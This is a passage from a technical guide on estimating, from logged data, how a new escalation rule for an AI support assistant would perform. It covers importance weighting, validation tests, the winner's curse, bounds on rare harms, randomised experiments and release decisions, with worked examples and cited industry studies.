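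| Will a new model's answers be better? | Both: grade regenerated answers and correct the grades with weighted residuals |
| Will an agent do better over many steps? | Re-running with simulated tools or a world model, mainly for ranking |
| How will people react to a decision the old system never made? | Neither, without an outcome model that extrapolates |
| Will users rephrase, leave or probe more once they know the rule? | Neither |

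A single release can need both methods. In the earlier case where candidate A ships with a new model that resolves only 87% of low-risk requests, weighting alone still gave an estimate of 0.86. The developer can regenerate the low-risk answers with the new model, correct their grades with human judgements, and use weighting only for the escalations, which the same reviewers will handle. If the corrected grades are accurate, the estimate is 0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.836, which is A's true value with the new model.

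## From the estimate to a decision about release

However a developer combines weighting and re-running, the result depends on many steps, and an error in any of them can be larger than the gain the developer hopes to find. The developer should test the procedure on questions with known answers before trusting it on a new rule.

### Testing the procedure on known answers

The easiest test is to estimate the old policy's value as if it were a candidate. Its observed value is 0.832, so the weighted estimate should be close to that. The numerators of the weights have to come from re-running the old system or from its configuration, and the denominators from the recovered propensities. If both came from the same fitted model, every weight would be 1 and the test would always pass. Suppose the developer's model puts the propensity of escalating a high-risk request at 0.40 when it is really 0.50.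 The estimate for the old policy is then 0.843. The gap is only 0.011, but that is about fifteen times its standard error, which is small because both values are computed from the same outcomes. The test can't detect a hidden confounder, because numerators and denominators that both leave it out still cancel.

A harder test is to predict the effect of a rule change that has already happened. The developer estimates the newer version's value from the older version's log, using a method fixed in advance, and compares the estimate with the success rate observed after the change. Suppose the estimate is 0.845 with a standard error of 0.006, and the observed rate is 0.829 with a standard error of 0.004. The difference of 0.016 has a standard error of √(0.006² + 0.004²), or 0.0072, so it is 2.2 standard errors from zero. A sound method would miss by at least that much about 3% of the time. The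 traffic may also have changed between the two periods, so a past experiment that ran both versions side by side is a better test.

The developer can also use a placebo outcome, which is an outcome the decision can't have affected. In the earlier example, staff gave long-standing customers priority for escalation, and the log did not store account history. Suppose 90% of long-standing customers and 60% of new ones paid the previous month's bill on time, and the billing system records whether each user did. Among high-risk requests, 78% of the escalated users paid on time, compared with 72% of the others. Escalation can't change a bill paid weeks earlier, so this gap of about three standard errors means the two groups differed from the start. A placebo outcome detects only confounders that are related to it, so the developer should try several.

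In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe similar checks on live tests that mix two rankers' results in one list. They compare quantities that should be equal, such as how often each ranker's listing comes first, and discard the test if they differ. They also tried a ranker that moved a random listing to the top, and the harm showed up in the mixed lists within a day. A developer can also check that an obviously bad rule gets a low estimate, if the log contains the decisions that rule would make.

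### How estimates have compared with live experiments

Fitted propensities did badly in a large test on advertising. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 Facebook experiments with random control groups to measure each campaign's true effect. They then ignored the control groups and compared users who had seen the ads with eligible users who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 features. For early outcomes such as page views, the median lift was 29% in the experiments, 83% when estimated by a method that combined propensity and outcome models, and 173% when estimated by matching on propensities. For purchases, the true figure was 5% and the estimates were 24% and 64%. They attribute the errors more to the data than to the models, because the choice of ad depends on details of each auction that platforms don't usually keep.

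Recorded probabilities remove that problem but not the noise. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) compared weighted estimates with the results of 39 past A/B tests (randomised live experiments) of a commercial recommender. Unclipped estimates were too noisy to support any decision, so the researchers clipped the weights at 100:

| Estimate | Correlation with live result | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
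|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Clipped, self-normalised | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Same, within groups of similar cases | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Same, within each context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

For candidate B, which escalates everything, clipping the weights at 10 lowered the self-normalised estimate to 0.87. Self-normalising within each risk group and then combining the groups in their original proportions gives the correct value of 0.90.

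In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) compared 12 recommendation systems at Spotify. With no normalising and almost no clipping, the system with the highest estimate appeared to be 2.6 times as good as the baseline. In the live test, it was 1.38 times as good and ranked fourth from last. The rank correlation between estimates and live results was 0.42. Clipping the weights at 100 made the standard errors about a tenth as large but lowered the correlation to 0.33. With self-normalising and a much higher clipping limit, the correlation was 0.64 and the two systems with the highest estimates were also the best two in the live test, although their estimated advantages were still far too large.

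Effects are harder to estimate for sequences of decisions, even short ones. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) compared four policies for shuffling playlists in a live test, and used the results to check estimates of how many of the first ten tracks users would play without skipping. The typical error was 1.89 tracks with weights for the whole sequence and 0.26 with a separate weight for each position. A method that multiplied weights over only as many earlier tracks as the effective sample size allowed had an error of 0.19. But the best and worst policies differed by only 0.23 tracks, so even this method may not be accurate enough to rank them.

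Good estimates from logged data have also been followed by live gains. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, randomise the choice of artwork for a small share of traffic and record the exact probabilities, which they consider the most important ingredient for estimates that track live results. Of three new models, only the one with the best estimate in all five display formats had a significant live gain, of 0.127%. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* reports that a model chosen from logged data later won a two-week A/B test.

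Some disagreement between offline estimates and live results comes from noise in the live experiments. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which the true offline and live effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, but the measured effects have a squared correlation of only 0.24. Such noise does not explain the Spotify rankings, because the live differences there were precise. Airbnb's two quick tests had correlations of 0.60 and 0.65 with later A/B tests, even though both quick tests used live traffic. Given these results, a developer should use old logs mainly to decide which rules to test live, which *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) describes as the usual practice.

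### Choosing among many candidates

A developer can evaluate hundreds of rules on one log, but the rule with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly by luck. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the top rule's estimate is biased upwards even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. The bias is worst for rules with large weights, because their estimates vary most.

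Suppose we compare candidate A, which has a true value of 0.86 and a standard error of 0.0055, with ten rules that escalate nearly everything. Each of the ten has a true value of 0.84 and, like B's plain estimate, a standard error of 0.038. If the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will have a higher estimate than A. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.90 on average, which is 0.06 above the true value. Estimates from the same log usually share some of their errors, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

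One remedy is to choose the best-looking rule on half of the log and estimate its value on the other half. The second estimate is unbiased, so it will average 0.84 for these rules. But its standard error is 0.054, and the developer may still have chosen the wrong rule. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) adds that splitting the data does not fix estimates from a biased outcome model, because the same bias affects both halves.

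Choosing the rule with the highest *lower confidence bound* improves the choice. With 11 candidates, the developer divides the 5% error rate by 11 and subtracts 2.61 standard errors from each estimate. Rule A's bound is about 0.846. Another rule would need an estimate of about 0.945 to beat it, and the chance that any of the other ten reaches that is about 3%. Kuzborskij and colleagues tested this approach with three candidates. Using their own bound, they chose the best policy in every simulated trial. On real data, choosing by point estimates repeatedly led to mistakes.

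*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that picking the best option does not require an unbiased estimate of its value, but a developer usually needs one, for example to judge whether A's gain justifies 600 more human reviews per 10,000 requests.

### Rare and severe harms

No average from these logs can rule out a rare disaster. If a harm has probability p per request, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. If the running log of 10,000 requests contains no serious injuries, the old policy's injury rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

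Weighting makes the limit looser, because the effective sample size roughly replaces n. The limit is 3/8,050 for A, or 3.7 in 10,000, and 3/610 for B, or 49 in 10,000. Even B's figure is optimistic, because the limit would be 60 in 10,000 if all the danger were in escalating low-risk requests, which happened only 400 times in the log. Showing that B's rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take an effective sample of 300,000, or about 4.9 million logged requests.

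Such a harm would hardly change the average outcome if it occurred. One injury in 10,000 requests lowers the success rate by 0.0001, about a fortieth of A's standard error, and counts the same as an unresolved billing question. The developer should therefore treat severe harm as a separate outcome with its own limit, and look for it with adversarial tests instead of waiting for it to appear in the logs. A small release isn't enough to rule out severe harm either, since 1,000 requests without an injury rule out only injury rates above 0.3%.

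### Randomising borderline requests

If the old assistant never escalated requests with risk scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the developer can find out how reviewers would handle them by escalating a few at random. Random escalation is acceptable only where careful reviewers would consider it reasonable either to escalate or not. The assistant should always escalate a request that signals imminent danger, even if randomizing the decision would give the analyst useful data.

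The direction of the randomisation also matters, because escalating a request that the assistant would have answered mainly takes up reviewers' time, while answering one that it would have escalated risks a worse result for the user. At the success rates in the example, answering 100 randomly chosen requests with scores above 0.8 would produce about 30 fewer successes than escalating them.

Escalating even a small share of borderline requests helps. In every 10,000 requests, 1,000 are borderline, so escalating 10% of those adds 100 reviews. Candidate A beats the old policy if humans would resolve more than 42% of borderline requests. If reviewers resolve 60 of the 100, the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, which is entirely above 42% and so favors Candidate A.

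Small differences take much longer to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% level, each arm of an experiment needs about

n = 7.84 × 2 × s × (1 − s) / d²

cases, where s is the success rate. Detecting a 3-point difference around a success rate of 70% takes about 3,700 cases per arm. With an even split, that means 7,300 borderline requests, or 73,000 requests in all. Escalating only 10% would require about 203,000 requests in all, but just 2,000 random escalations instead of 3,700. A lower rate therefore takes longer and uses less of the reviewers' time.

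An experiment is most efficient when it randomises only requests on which the two rules disagree. If a new rule raises the success rate from 40% to 70% on a tenth of requests and changes nothing else, the overall gain is 3 points. Detecting the effect takes about 2,300 cases per arm across all traffic but only 40 per arm among the affected requests. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* concludes more generally that weighting can make A/B tests more precise when the two policies are similar.

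### Designing the next log

A developer who expects to evaluate more rules can choose the randomisation with those rules in mind. Douglas and colleagues describe a trade-off between reward and coverage. The plain estimate is noisiest when a success gets a large weight, so the old system should often take actions that succeed, but it must also take the actions that the candidate would. For one known candidate, the best logging probability is proportional to

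π(a | x) × √m(x, a)

where π is the candidate's probability of the action and m the action's success rate. Suppose one item succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the candidate chooses the weaker item 90% of the time. The best logging policy chooses it only 75% of the time. It gives a more precise estimate than running the candidate would, and users get better recommendations in the meantime.

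The best logging policy for evaluating a candidate that never chooses at random, such as A, is the candidate itself, which doesn't help a developer who wants to avoid running it. If the developer knows nothing about the candidates or the success rates, choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error. When there are several possible candidates, Douglas and colleagues replace π with the square root of the average of π² across the candidates. In the running example, a logging policy designed this way to evaluate both "answer everything" and "escalate everything" would escalate 57% of high-risk requests and 51% of low-risk ones. This would require about 5,200 reviews per 10,000 requests, compared with 1,400 under the old policy, so a real design also needs a limit on reviews.

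In their simulations, a policy that chose with equal probability among the actions with the highest predicted success came close to the best possible accuracy when it used about as many actions as the candidate. They also recommend pulling noisy predictions towards their average before using them to set probabilities. They have not tried the designs on live systems. The square-root rule applies only to plain weighting. With a good doubly robust estimate, the best logging policy depends on how variable each action's outcomes are rather than on how often it succeeds. The two items above have equally variable outcomes, so the best logging policy would again be the candidate itself.

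Whatever the design, each record should contain:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Decision and probability | The final choice and its probability when the system made it, after any filters or overrides |
| Available options | Every decision open to the system, such as whether any reviewer was on duty |
| Inputs | The full context, including scores, thresholds and tool results that the system would otherwise discard |
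| System version | The model, instructions, filters and settings |
| Experiment arm | The assigned arm, the share of traffic in each arm, and whether the draw was per user or per request |
| Outcome | The result, who judged it, and when the outcome window closed, with missing results marked as missing |

Saving the inputs matters most when a fixed rule makes the decision. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system that passes a query to a human when its confidence is low. If such a system's log omits the confidence score, an analyst can't tell which queries were near the threshold or which had no chance of reaching a human.

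### Reporting the estimate and deciding

The report on a candidate should show sampling error, missing support and possible confounding separately, because each calls for a different response. Ozolcer and Bae published a table of data-quality and calibration figures with their estimates, which is a good habit. For candidate A, the main entries might be as follows, first with the log in which a coin toss decided high-risk escalations and then with the log in which a fixed threshold did:

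| Entry | Coin-toss log | Fixed-threshold log |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value (old policy 0.832) | 0.860 | 0.79 to 0.89 |
| With 95% sampling error | 0.852 to 0.868 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Unsupported share of traffic | 0% | 10% |
| Range if a hidden factor could double or halve the odds of the old decision | 0.826 to 0.877 | 0.786 to 0.892 |
| Effective sample size | 8,050 | 8,600 |
| Upper limit on severe harm, if none seen | 3.7 in 10,000 | None for the unsupported 10% |
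| Human reviews per 10,000 (old policy 1,400) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Next step | Ship gradually | Experiment first |

The report should also state the outcome, the period, the population, the results of the tests on known answers, and how many candidates the developer compared.

The developer should *ship gradually* if the interval for the gain excludes zero after adjusting for the number of candidates, the unsupported share is too small to reverse the result, the procedure has passed its tests, and a hidden confounder strong enough to reverse the result is implausible. The last condition holds if a recorded coin toss decided which requests to escalate. If staff decided, the sensitivity range for A includes the old policy's 0.832, so the developer should experiment first.

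A team should *experiment first* if the sign of the gain depends on unsupported requests or on a plausible confounder, and either decision would be acceptable for the requests in question. It should *stop* if even the top of the estimated range would not justify the cost, or if the rule could cause severe harm that no safe test can rule out. It should also halt the release if the method fails a test with a known answer, until someone finds the cause.

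A team with a long record of launches can use that record to set its thresholds. In an illustration by Schultzberg, a team ships a change without an A/B test only if the chance of no benefit is at most 10%. It ships 14% of changes, drops 6% and tests the other 80%. In 183 real headline experiments, no change qualified for release under the same kind of rule, because an AI judge's ratings of clarity hardly predicted clicks. Schultzberg warns that a team that ships without live tests can no longer check whether its estimates are accurate, and recommends running experiments on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise ship untested.

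During a gradual release of A, the developer should keep a random group of users on the old rule, so that the live gain can be compared with the estimate. Releasing A to 5% of traffic adds only about 30 reviews per 10,000 requests, compared with 600 for a full release, which is too few to show what happens when the reviewers' queue grows. The developer should check the success rate of high-risk escalations at every step, and halt the release if it falls towards 0.56, where A's advantage disappears.
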